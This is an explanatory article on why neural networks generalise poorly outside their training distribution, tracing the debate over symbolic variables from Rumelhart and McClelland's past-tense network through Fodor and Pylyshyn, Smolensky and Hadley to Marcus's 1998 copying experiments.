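# Why neural networks generalise poorly outside their training distribution, and the debate over symbolic variables

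## Training data, new data and variables: the ideas the debate rests on

A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. After training, it usually does well on new cases that resemble its examples. It often does worse on cases that differ from them, and sometimes fails at things a child would find trivial. Statisticians and machine learning researchers call this the problem of out-of-distribution generalisation. Since the 1980s, some cognitive scientists have argued that part of this problem arises because people reason with variables, which are placeholders like the *x* in "twice *x*", while ordinary networks have no built-in variables. Others reply that a network can learn to do whatever a variable would let it do.

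*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) connects the disagreement to engineers' practical choice between making networks bigger and combining them with explicit symbolic machinery, and to the danger of relying on a model in settings its training data never covered.

### Networks, embeddings and attention

A network is made of units, each of which takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and outputs a single number. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that the word "neural" survives only for historical reasons. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Layer $j$ computes $x_j = \sigma(W_j x_{j-1} + b_j)$, where $W_j$ is a table of weights, $b_j$ is a list of constants and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. A common choice for $\sigma$ turns negative numbers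 into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's output is then a surface of flat pieces joined at creases, which is why Freeborn accepts the description of networks as sophisticated curve fitters. Past the last crease in any direction, the surface continues straight, whatever the real relationship is there.

Training starts from random weights. A program compares the network's output on an example with the desired output and computes the error. According to Aalto University's online course *Neural Networks for Language*, backpropagation then calculates how the error would change with each weight, and gradient descent uses the result to move every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Over many repetitions, the errors on the examples shrink. No step in the procedure uses any case outside the examples. The large language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable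 numbers and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Words have to enter a network as numbers. In the 1980s and 1990s, modellers often gave each word its own unit, which was on for that word and off for every other, or used a set of units to represent features such as sounds. Current language models instead represent each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Training moves the points until words with similar uses lie close together, so *sweet* ends up near *honey* and *candy* and far from *soup*. Much of a network's success with unfamiliar sentences comes from this closeness, because the network treats a word roughly as it treats the word's neighbours.

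*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models today. A transformer revises each token's embedding, layer after layer, with information from other tokens. Attention heads fetch this information. A head computes a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for every token it can draw on. The better a token's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the revision. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the word *it*, a head may draw on both *chicken* and *road*, because *it* could still refer to either. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own weights.

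### The training distribution, and three ways to leave it

Training examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's scans or one decade's web pages. Statisticians describe the source as a probability distribution, called the training distribution, and usually assume that each example is drawn from it independently. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) use the standard setup in *Into the danger zone*: a model learns from $m$ independent draws from a distribution $\varrho$, and the question is how large its error will be on cases from a distribution $\mu$.

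The easiest case is $\mu = \varrho$, where the training data and the new data come from the same distribution. A developer shuffles the data, holds some out, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the held-out part. The score is good evidence of how the model will perform on further cases from the same source, but no evidence of how it will perform on cases from any other source. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases deliberately drawn from a different distribution.

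The distinction can affect what we can conclude from an experiment. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) used it to criticise a much-cited network by Jeffrey Elman that predicted the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. Elman had generated the test sentences in the same way as the training sentences, so it was unclear how much a good score reflected generalisation rather than memory.

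New data can differ from the training data in many ways, but experimenters have mostly used one of three kinds of change. A network that copes with one kind may not cope with another.

Some tests combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, someone who has heard a new name only as the subject of sentences can immediately use it as an object. The name and the object role are both familiar, but their combination is new. Marcus cites experiments by Tomasello and Olguin (1993) in which children under 23 months used nonsense nouns in this way.

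Other tests use inputs that are larger or longer than any in training. Marcus describes models of reading that give each syllable position its own set of units. A word with one more syllable than any training word activates units whose weights were not adjusted during training. This difficulty comes partly from how the modeller encoded the input.

A third group of tests keeps the task and the right answers but changes something else about the input, such as the background of a photograph, the style of a drawing or the hospital that supplied a scan. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) gives a small example, in which a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, was fairly accurate on printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9. A person who can read a handwritten 7 can easily read a printed one. Statisticians classify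 such changes more formally, by which part of the probability distribution changes.

### Variables, values and a copy instruction

The argument about variables is about what happens inside the system. A variable is a placeholder that can stand for any member of a class, and its value is whatever it currently stands for. Binding links a variable to its value. In "*x* loves *y*", Peter loving John and John loving Peter involve the same two people and the same relation, and differ only in who is bound to *x* and who to *y*.

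A computer, for example, keeps the value of a variable in a register, a row of switches that are each on or off, written 1 or 0. A copy instruction moves the contents of one register into another. Marcus points out that an 8-bit processor will copy the string 11111111 correctly even if every string it has handled before ended in 0. It can do this because the circuit has a separate connection for each position, every connection does the same thing, and none of them depends on earlier strings. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's later book *The Algebraic Mind*, compares the process to pouring water from one row of buckets into another, bucket by bucket.

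An operation over a variable is a procedure that works the same way whatever value the variable holds. Copying is one example, but looking something up in a table is not. A table that pairs 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel gives the right output for those four inputs but has no entry for 5. Testing only inputs that are in the table may not reveal whether a system uses a table or a rule.

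This is why Marcus builds the case on universal one-to-one mappings, rules that hold for every member of a class and give each input a different output. Copying and adding *-ing* to a verb are both examples. Since every new input needs a new output, memorised answers can't help. Given the invented verb *outgorbachev*, English speakers easily produce *outgorbacheving*, a form they have never met.

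People do not always generalise so freely. The same chapter describes an experiment by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan (1996) in which volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers adjusted their aim, but the adjustment faded quickly with distance from those locations. In that task people behaved rather like the curve fitters described earlier. The claim at issue is therefore that *some* human abilities need operations over variables, and which ones is an empirical question. The definition also allows networks to have variables. Marcus accepts that a network could be wired to bind and copy, for instance by giving each variable its own bank of units. The debate is over whether networks without such wiring can do the same things.

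### Why the data never settle the answer

In an example from Marcus, a learner sees that 2 gives 2, 4 gives 4, 6 gives 6 and 8 gives 8. Nearly everyone would say that 7 should give 7. Marcus observes that another rule fits the data just as well: if the number is even, repeat it; otherwise subtract one. Under that rule, 7 gives 6. The learner can't tell from the four examples which rule is right, because both rules give the same answers for all of them.

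The second rule is about as natural as the obvious one when the numbers are written in binary, as a computer would write them. Then 2, 4, 6 and 8 become 0010, 0100, 0110 and 1000, which all end in 0, in both the input and the output. A learner that treats each digit separately has seen no evidence for a final 1, so it might reasonably conclude that the last output digit is always 0 and that the others are copied from the input. Given 7, which is 0111, it would return 0110, which is 6.

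A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to choose one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Without one, a learner could not answer any question about a new case, so the term is not a criticism. Ord (2024) notes in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and that people narrow them down with extra requirements such as smoothness or simplicity. A network's bias comes from the layout of its units, the encoding of its inputs and the training procedure.

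That bias plainly has a large effect on how networks generalise. Freeborn recounts experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2017) in which networks with millions of weights perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, though the same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. A model flexible enough to memorise noise could in principle have memorised the real data too and learned nothing general from it. Something led it to a solution that generalises, and a common guess is that the training procedure favours simpler solutions. But a solution that is simpler for a network need not be simpler for a person. Marcus quotes a 1987 warning by Denker and colleagues that the solutions humans seem to prefer are not the ones a network picks from the vast number available.

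When a model's bias suits the problem, the model can predict well far from its training data. Adcock and colleagues prove this for holomorphic functions, which are smooth in a very strong sense and common in physics and engineering. If the function depends weakly enough on most of its inputs, and measurement noise is ignored, the error keeps shrinking as examples are added, even if every test case lies outside the region the examples came from. How far outside the test cases can lie depends on how smooth the function is. Because the guarantee relies on smoothness, it does not extend to grammar or to arithmetic on strings of digits.

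### Interpolation and extrapolation in thousands of dimensions

Networks are often said to interpolate well and extrapolate badly, meaning that they can handle inputs between their training examples but not beyond them. On a number line, the distinction is clear. If the training examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, handling the input 5 is interpolation and handling 20 is extrapolation.

The troublesome case in Marcus's puzzle, 7, lies between training examples on the number line, so handling it is interpolation. When the numbers are written as four binary digits, it is no longer interpolation, even though the number and the rule are the same. Every training example ends in 0, while 7 is 0111, so it differs from them in a direction along which the data never vary. Ord thinks such cases deserve a separate name, hyperpolation.

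*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) examines how often new data meets the usual geometric definition of interpolation. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training points, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. It falls outside if it lies farther than every training point in any one direction, and real inputs can have thousands of dimensions, which allow a great many directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, a known theorem shows that interpolation becomes likely only with about $2^{d/2}/d$ training examples. That is about 11 trillion examples for 100 dimensions, and about $10^{115}$ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

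Photographs are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real collections, including the internal representations of a trained image network. They took the network's 512-number description of each picture in ImageNet, a large photo collection, and kept a random selection of those numbers. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20, 26% did, and with 30, about 1% did. They concluded that successful networks extrapolate practically all the time, and that the geometric definition therefore does not predict how well a model will do.

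Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. Data can lie along a curve inside a much larger space, and a point halfway along the curve is between its ends when measured along the curve, but outside their hull, which is the straight line joining them. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks on two standard image collections, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the accuracy, and in that compressed space the great majority of test images fell inside the hull of the training data. Even there, being inside the hull was a poor guide to whether the network would be right, and closeness to training examples was a better one.

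Freeborn concludes that both sides are probably right, each about a different space. That seems fair, but "extrapolation" then means little until someone specifies the space. Marcus uses the terms differently again. He informally counts an input as interpolation if all its feature values occurred in training, in any combination. If a network is trained on 101 and 011, Marcus would count 111 as interpolation because each digit has already appeared in its position, whereas Balestriero and colleagues would count it as extrapolation because no weighted average of 101 and 011 equals 111.

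## 1986 to 1994: networks without rules, and the argument from systematicity

Many English-speaking children say *went* correctly for a while and then begin to say *goed*, which they have probably never heard from an adult. Linguists took such mistakes as evidence that children had learned a rule, something like "add *-ed* to the verb", and were applying it too widely. A 1958 experiment by Jean Berko also suggested that children use such a rule, because those who learned an invented verb, *rick*, tended to give its past tense as *ricked*.

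Rumelhart and McClelland offered a different explanation in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986). They built a neural network that went through similar stages but contained no explicit rules. They compared it to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other, without any rule specifying the pattern. The network became one of the most influential pieces of evidence for connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain how the mind works.

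### The past-tense network

The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with every input connected directly to every output. It took in the sound of a verb's root and produced the sound of a past tense. Each unit stood for a sequence of three phonetic features and turned on if that sequence occurred anywhere in the word. The word *came*, for example, turned on the unit for a stop consonant followed by a vowel and then a nasal. No unit stood for a whole verb, the concept of a verb stem, or the ending *-ed*.

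During training, a program changed an output unit's connections only when the unit was wrong. If the unit was off and should have been on, the program strengthened the connections to it from all the active inputs. If the unit was on and should have been off, the program weakened those connections.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, until it did well on them. Then they added 410 more verbs, about four fifths of them regular. Performance on the common irregular verbs dropped at once, and for roughly twenty passes through the list the network favoured forms like *gived* over forms like *gave*. Performance then slowly recovered, and after 190 passes the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

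A toy version in the same chapter shows why the dip occurs. It had eight inputs and eight outputs, and each input pattern switched on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular pattern was to keep the first two and swap the last, so 2-5-8 became 2-5-7. The one exception among the 18 possible patterns was 1-4-7, which stayed the same. The network was first trained on just the exception and one regular pair, and it began to learn them as two unrelated facts. When the full set arrived, 17 of every 18 examples pushed the connections towards swapping, so the network swapped the exception too. It could learn the exception only once the regular patterns were causing few errors, and so few changes to the connections. After 500 passes the network nearly always got it right.

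The full network also got more than 90% of the sound features right on 86 verbs outside its training set. It had learned minor patterns as well as the main one, and produced *clung* alongside *clinged* and *wept* alongside *weeped*. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that "add *-ed*" describes what speakers do but is not a rule in their heads, and that a child need not discover that there are rules.

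### What Pinker and Prince objected to

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince distinguished two claims a connectionist might make. What they called implementational connectionism holds that the mind follows rules and that networks explain how the brain carries them out, much as circuits explain how a computer runs a program. Eliminative connectionism holds that networks replace the rules, which are at best a rough summary of behaviour. They also allowed for intermediate positions, in which networks would lead psychologists to new kinds of symbols and rules. They took Rumelhart and McClelland to be arguing for the eliminative position, and examined the past-tense network in detail to see whether it supported that view.

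Their most general objection is that the network has no variable for "stem". The English rule adds an ending to a stem, whatever the stem sounds like. The network only links particular sounds to particular sounds, so it may produce no past tense for a new verb with unfamiliar sounds. Many languages also form words by repeating a stem, as if English made *boom-boom* from *boom*. The network could learn to do this for stems resembling those in its training set, but it has no way to represent "copy the stem" in general.

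Other objections concern the way Rumelhart and McClelland encoded words. The Australian language Oykangand distinguishes *albal*, "straight", from *albalbal*, "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same runs of three sounds, so an encoding that records only which runs occur can't tell them apart. Under this encoding, reversing a word, such as turning *pit* into *tip*, is also as easy to learn as copying it, though no language is known to mark anything by reversal. Sound alone doesn't determine the past tense either. *Ring* becomes *rang* while *wring* becomes *wrung*, and a baseball player who hits a catchable fly ball has *flied out*, not *flown out*. A modeller could fix some of these problems with a better encoding, or with extra inputs for a word's meaning and origin, but the missing variable is harder to supply without giving up the eliminative claim.

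The two sides also read the test results differently. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the network produced the correct past tense as the only strong candidate. For another 12, it produced the correct form along with at least one wrong one, such as *membled* beside *mailed* and *toureder* beside *toured*. It produced only wrong forms for six verbs, and nothing strong enough to count for another six, including *jump* and *soak*. Rumelhart and McClelland included the 12 mixed cases in their 60 successes, while Pinker and Prince included them in their 24 failures. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children gave the regular ending to Berko's invented verbs only 51% of the time. But adults know the past tense of *soak*, and the network had been through its list of verbs about 200 times, so the stricter count seems better for judging it as a speaker who has finished learning.

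Pinker and Prince's developmental objection is more damaging to the original result. The network's performance dipped just when the share of regular verbs in its training jumped from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had justified the jump by supposing that children first learn the most common verbs, which are mostly irregular, and then learn many others quickly. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children's speech and found that regular verbs stayed close to half of each child's verb vocabulary throughout, with no rise before mistakes like *goed* began. So the network's most childlike behaviour depended on a jump in the share of regular verbs that children don't seem to experience.

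### Ploamph and smairf

Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested the central prediction. If people have a rule that applies to any stem, they should be able to add *-ed* to a verb however strange it sounds. If they generalise from similar verbs, as the network does, they should find this harder the stranger the verb sounds.

Prasada and Pinker invented 60 verbs. Half resembled irregular verbs to varying degrees, and people treated these much as a network would. They were fairly willing to turn *spling* into *splung*, but less willing to change the vowel when the invented verb was less like real irregular ones. The other half ranged from verbs like *plip*, which rhymes with many regular verbs, through *smaig* to *ploamph*, which breaks the rules of English sound structure. Prasada and Pinker gave the same verbs to a copy of Rumelhart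 and McClelland's network. They also trained it on regular verbs alone, to remove any interference from irregular ones, and separately trained it just to repeat the stem. The table gives the number of correct forms out of ten for each kind of verb, with people's scores averaged over the volunteers.

| Invented verbs | People, adding *-ed* | Network, adding *-ed* | Network trained only on regular verbs | Network repeating the stem |
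|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like many regular verbs (*plip*) | 9.5 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Unlike existing verbs (*smaig*) | 9.3 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Very unlike existing verbs (*ploamph*) | 8.9 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The network's wrong answers could be very odd. It gave *sprurice* for *smairf*, *freezled* for *frilg*, and *leefloag* for *smeej*. People rated the past tenses of strange verbs as less natural, but they rated the verbs themselves as less natural too, and adding the ending did not lower the ratings further.

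The last column shows that the network could repeat even *ploamph*-like stems, so it had no general difficulty with strange words and had managed something very close to copying. Prasada and Pinker explain that repeating a stem only requires each sound feature to activate the same feature in the output, and training on ordinary verbs had already built those links. Adding an ending depended on combinations of features, partly because the ending has three pronunciations (compare *walked*, *jogged* and *patted*) and partly because the encoding treats sounds at the end of a word differently. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this network as a model of adults, but weaker evidence about networks with other encodings.

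Prasada and Pinker favoured a compromise in which irregular verbs are stored in a memory that generalises by similarity, as a network does, and a rule adds *-ed* when that memory supplies no past tense. Connectionists continued to reject the rule. McClelland and Patterson argue that a true rule should appear suddenly in a child's speech and ignore a verb's sound and meaning, whereas the evidence shows gradual learning and some influence from both. That counts against the strictest version of the rule theory, but Prasada and Pinker had allowed for a version in which people also remember some regular past tenses, which would produce small effects of similarity. Their version does rule out complete failure on strange verbs, which the network showed and people did not. After 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear which side had won, though they credited the model with moving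 much research on language towards the statistics of what learners hear.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The past tense is a small part of language, and a later network might always handle it better. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an argument that would apply to any network. Their argument is about thought in general and runs roughly as follows.

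1. Being able to think one thing brings with it the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this systematicity. Language gives the clearest evidence: no native speaker understands one of those sentences and not the other, while a tourist with a phrase book could easily know one and not the other.
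2. This is true of minds quite generally, so it can't be a coincidence. A theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from parts. The thought that John loves the girl contains symbols for John, for loving and for the girl, in an arrangement that settles who loves whom. Someone who has those symbols and that kind of arrangement already has everything needed for the reverse thought. Mental processes respond to the arrangement, so a step such as inferring P from "P and Q" works the same way whatever P and Q are.
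4. Connectionist networks have no such parts. A unit for "John loves the girl" might activate a unit for "John", but activating something is different from containing it. An engineer could just as well build a network with a unit for the first thought and none for the reverse.
5. So connectionism, as a theory of the mind, does not explain systematicity.

The obvious reply is to reject the fourth step and build a network that does have structured representations. Fodor and Pylyshyn answer with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) describes and then disputes. A network that merely associates unstructured items can't account for much of our thinking, while one that works with structured representations only shows how a brain might implement a symbol system. Nobody disputed that a network could implement one; Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves pointed out that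 simple units could be wired into a general-purpose computer. But psychologists would then still need the symbols to explain thought, so the eliminative position would fail.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the fourth step misdescribes the field, since connectionists had often tried to give networks structured representations. If they are right, the disagreement is about whether every such network merely implements a classical symbol system.

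### Is thought that systematic, and would symbols make it so?

The first premise is less secure than the example of John and the girl suggests, because human abilities have gaps. Prasada and Pinker mention that when English speakers complete "I stride, I strode, I have ...", most are unhappy with both *stridden* and *strided*. This gap is in word forms rather than thoughts, but reasoning has gaps too. In the psychologist Peter Wason's card task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Few choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but far more do when it is about who is old enough to drink beer. If people applied one procedure to every P and Q, what the rule is about should matter less.

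A defender of the argument can attribute these failures to limits of memory and attention, as linguists do when people lose track of a long sentence. Even if that explanation is wrong, the argument can rest on a weaker premise. People who understand "John loves the girl" do seem able to understand "the girl loves John", and any theory of the mind has to explain at least that.

The third premise has a different weakness, which is that structured symbols allow a system to be systematic but do not force it to be. A grammar in which every sentence has the form *X loves Y*, and *John* or *the girl* can fill either place, produces both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences. If the grammar is changed so that only *John* can be X and only *the girl* can be Y, it is still a symbol system and its sentences still have parts, but it can no longer produce "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn fault connectionism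 because one can build an unsystematic network, but it is just as easy to build an unsystematic symbol system. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later developed this objection at length.

Fodor and Pylyshyn can get systematicity from symbols only by adding that the mind's rules apply to broad classes, such as all nouns. They could defend this assumption by saying that such rules are simpler than rules with special restrictions, so a learner that uses symbols will tend to find them. That is plausible, but it is a claim about inductive bias, so it shows only that networks may be less likely to become systematic, not that they cannot.

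### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the most detailed reply to the dilemma. He agreed that thoughts have constituents, but denied that a network with constituents must merely implement a symbol system. His 1990 paper, *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems*, described how a network could represent constituents.

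The method gives a list of numbers, or vector, to each filler (such as John) and to each role (such as the one who loves). To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a table called their tensor product. To represent the whole structure, it adds the tables together:

$$S = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a filler, $r_i$ is the role it fills and $\otimes$ is the tensor product. Suppose that John is $(1, 2)$ and Mary is $(3, 1)$, that the role of lover is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and that the role of loved one is $(0.8, -0.6)$. If John loves Mary, the two bindings and their sum are

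$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 1.2 & 1.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2.4 & -1.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find out who the lover is, the network multiplies the sum by the role of lover. The top row gives $3 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 1$ and the bottom row gives $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$, so the answer is $(1, 2)$, which is John. Multiplying by the other role gives $(3, 1)$, which is Mary.

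If Mary loves John instead, the sum has rows $(2.6, 1.8)$ and $(2.2, -0.4)$, so the network can tell the two situations apart. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would have given $(4, 3)$ in both cases. A network can also turn one situation's table into the other's by multiplying it once by the matrix with rows $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.28, -0.96)$. This swaps the roles whoever fills them, so it is an operation over variables in Marcus's sense, carried out entirely by multiplying and adding.

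The recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles and have length one. With other role vectors, the network has to unbind each role using a vector slightly different from the role vector itself, and if there are more roles than a role vector has numbers, the fillers start to interfere with each other. To represent "Ann thinks that John loves Mary", the network has to use the whole table as a filler in a larger structure, and each further level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed.

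Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these constituents are not real parts. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page and can have its own effects, but no entry in the table with rows $(3, -1)$ and $(2, 1)$ corresponds to John. They also argued that a network need not use tensor products, so systematicity would still be an accident. Smolensky held that the numbers cause the network's behaviour, while the constituents explain what the numbers have in common across different thoughts.

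The first objection is mostly about what should count as a part, which matters little to generalisation because the swap works for any filler either way. The second is stronger, but it also applies to symbol systems. Smolensky showed that a network can bind fillers to roles, but he chose the roles and the binding method by hand. His work did not show whether a network would learn anything similar through training, and researchers began to find tensor products in trained networks only much later.

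### Hadley's levels of systematicity

Robert Hadley's *Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning* (1994) made the dispute easier to test by asking how far a new sentence could differ from the training sentences before a learner failed. The answer depends on which positions each word occupied in the training sentences.

A learner is weakly systematic if it can handle new combinations of words as long as each word has already occurred in the same grammatical position. For example, a weakly systematic learner whose training set includes "cats chase mice" and "mice fear dogs" can handle "cats chase dogs", because it has already seen *cats* as a subject and *dogs* as an object.

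Strong systematicity also requires the learner to handle words in positions where they have never occurred in training. If *Tom* appears in training only as a subject, as in "Tom sees Mary", the learner must still understand "Mary sees Tom", both on its own and inside a longer sentence such as "Ann knows that Mary sees Tom". Hadley also described an intermediate level, at which a learner can handle new sentences that contain other sentences, but only if each word in the inner sentence has already appeared in the same position in a simple sentence.

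In the example of John and the girl, a learner that has met both *John* and *the girl* as subjects and as objects needs only weak systematicity to understand the reversed sentence. Hadley thought that people have strong systematicity. The toddlers mentioned earlier are evidence for this, because they used newly learned nonsense nouns in positions where they had not heard them. None of the connectionist language models that Hadley reviewed, including Elman's word-predicting network, had clearly achieved strong systematicity. In most cases the modellers had not tested for it, because they had put nearly every word in nearly every position during training.

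## 1998: Marcus's argument that networks cannot leave their training space

Hadley's list of failures did not prove that the next network would also fail, but in 1998 Marcus gave a reason to expect that it would. He argued that the standard training procedure adjusts each unit's connections separately, so a rule learned by some units does not carry over to a unit that hasn't been trained on it.

The argument concerns two network designs popular at the time. In a feedforward network, activity runs one way from inputs to outputs, usually through a layer of "hidden" units. A simple recurrent network, the design behind Elman's word predictor, processes a sequence one item at a time and has extra "context" units. After each word, these copy the hidden units' activity and feed it back to the hidden units along with the next word, so the network keeps some record of earlier words. Elman gave every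 word one input unit and one output unit of its own, and read each output unit's activity as an estimate of how likely that word was to come next.

### Which inputs lie outside the training space

Marcus's definitions apply to inputs made of features that are either on or off. The input space contains every possible combination of features, and the training set contains the combinations the network meets during training. The training space contains the training set and every other combination whose individual feature values all occurred in training. Marcus describes generalisation within this space as interpolation.

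An input space of ten binary digits has 1,024 members. If the training set contains only even numbers, every odd number lies outside the training space, because no training example has a 1 in the last place. A few well-chosen even numbers produce the same training space as all 512 of them, so adding more even numbers still leaves the odd numbers outside it.

Whether an item lies outside the training space depends as much on the modeller's encoding as on the choice of examples. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, each with 12 people. Given a person and a relationship, the network had to name the relative. Hinton deliberately gave each person a separate input unit, so that the input revealed nothing about who resembled whom and the network had to learn it. Marcus reports that after learning 100 of the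 104 facts, the network got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. Those four facts were about people who had appeared in training, but a new family member would need a new input unit and would therefore lie outside the training space. Someone who hears that Dweezil is Moon's sibling knows at once that Moon is Dweezil's, whereas Hinton's network would have to learn the second fact separately.

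James McClelland's 1989 model of how children learn about balance beams has the same limitation. It predicted which side of a beam would go down. For each side, it had one unit for each number of weights and one for each distance from the middle, both from one to five. Three weights on the left switched on the left-hand "3" unit. Six weights would need an untrained unit, although a person who understands balance beams has no special trouble with six.

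### Odd numbers, roses and reversed strings

Marcus tested the idea on a simple rule, copying the input. A feedforward network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs learned to copy all 1,024 ten-digit binary strings when it was trained on all of them. When it was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, it failed on odd ones. Given ten 1s, it output nine 1s and a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers made no difference. Marcus informally gave adults a five-digit version, and they all copied the final 1.

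Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, repeated the five-digit version 100 times with a network that had no hidden units. It copied every even number correctly but only 12% of the odd ones. The few successes presumably came from random starting weights that were large enough to switch on the last output.

The second simulation used a simple recurrent network with a vocabulary of 13 words. Marcus trained it on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip", then gave it "a blicket is a ...". People finish the sentence with *blicket*, but the network did not. Depending on its random starting weights, it predicted *rose* or *tulip*, or nothing in particular.

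These sentences are artificial, but ordinary language often requires the same kind of link. To understand "Dweezil loved himself", a reader has to connect *himself* to Dweezil in particular, even if the name is new. Elman's network did well at subject-verb agreement, which requires less. To choose between *chase* and *chases*, the network only needs to track whether the subject was singular or plural, not whether it was cats or dogs.

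The networks failed even when they had seen a final 1, or the word *blicket*, in other training. Marcus first trained the copying network on all the strings, odd ones included. He then taught it to reverse strings using only even numbers, and it could not reverse odd ones, for example by turning 11001 into 10011. Similarly, training the recurrent network on "the bee sniffs the blicket" did not help it complete "a blicket is a ...".

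A person in the reversal experiment would remember how to copy while learning to reverse, but the network had to overwrite one skill with the other. *Relations between Variables* describes a version without this difference. Marcus added an input that indicated whether the network should copy a four-digit string or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all 16 strings, but to copy only those that ended in 0. It failed to copy 1111, even though many of the inversion examples had included a final 1.

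### How the weight-update rule produces the failure

Backpropagation changes the weight on the connection from unit $a$ to output unit $j$ by

$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta\,\delta_j\,y_a, \qquad \delta_j = (t_j - y_j)\,y_j(1 - y_j)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a constant that sets the size of each step. The sending unit has activity $y_a$, the output unit has activity $y_j$ and target $t_j$, and $\delta_j$ is the error signal.

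Suppose a network with four inputs connected directly to four outputs is learning to copy 0110. The learning rate is 0.5, and every output unit has an activity of 0.6. The third output should be 1, so its error signal is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.096$. The fourth should be 0, so its error signal is $-0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = -0.144$. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the output's error signal times the input's activity.

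| Connection from | To the third output (target 1) | To the fourth output (target 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First digit, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second digit, 1 | +0.048 | −0.072 |
| Third digit, 1 | +0.048 | −0.072 |
| Fourth digit, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row illustrates what Marcus calls input independence. When an input's activity is zero, the whole expression is zero, so none of that input's weights change. In a training set of even numbers, the last input is always zero, so its weights keep their random starting values however long training lasts.

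The right-hand column illustrates output independence. The changes depend on the fourth output's own target and activity, not on what happens at the other three outputs. Those three may be learning to match their inputs, but no term in the equation transmits this to the fourth. The fourth output has only had a target of 0, so training keeps pushing it down. When the network is given 0111, the trained connections push the last output towards 0 and the untrained one adds a small random amount, so the answer is usually 0110.

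Adding hidden units does not change the outcome. The outputs share the same hidden units, and errors at all the outputs shape what those units respond to, so training one output can affect the others. But the connections from the hidden units to each output are still adjusted using only that output's own errors, and the last output has never had a training example in which it should be on.

The network follows the rule that turns 7 into 6 in the earlier puzzle, which fits the even numbers as well as copying does. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes one sense in which that rule is also simpler. The paper treats rules as polynomials and ranks them by degree, the largest number of inputs that any term multiplies together. If some inputs never vary in training, the lowest-degree rule that fits the data treats them as constants. Marcus accepts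 that the network is not wrong in any absolute sense. He objects that its guess differs from the one people make, which matters if the network is meant to be a model of people.

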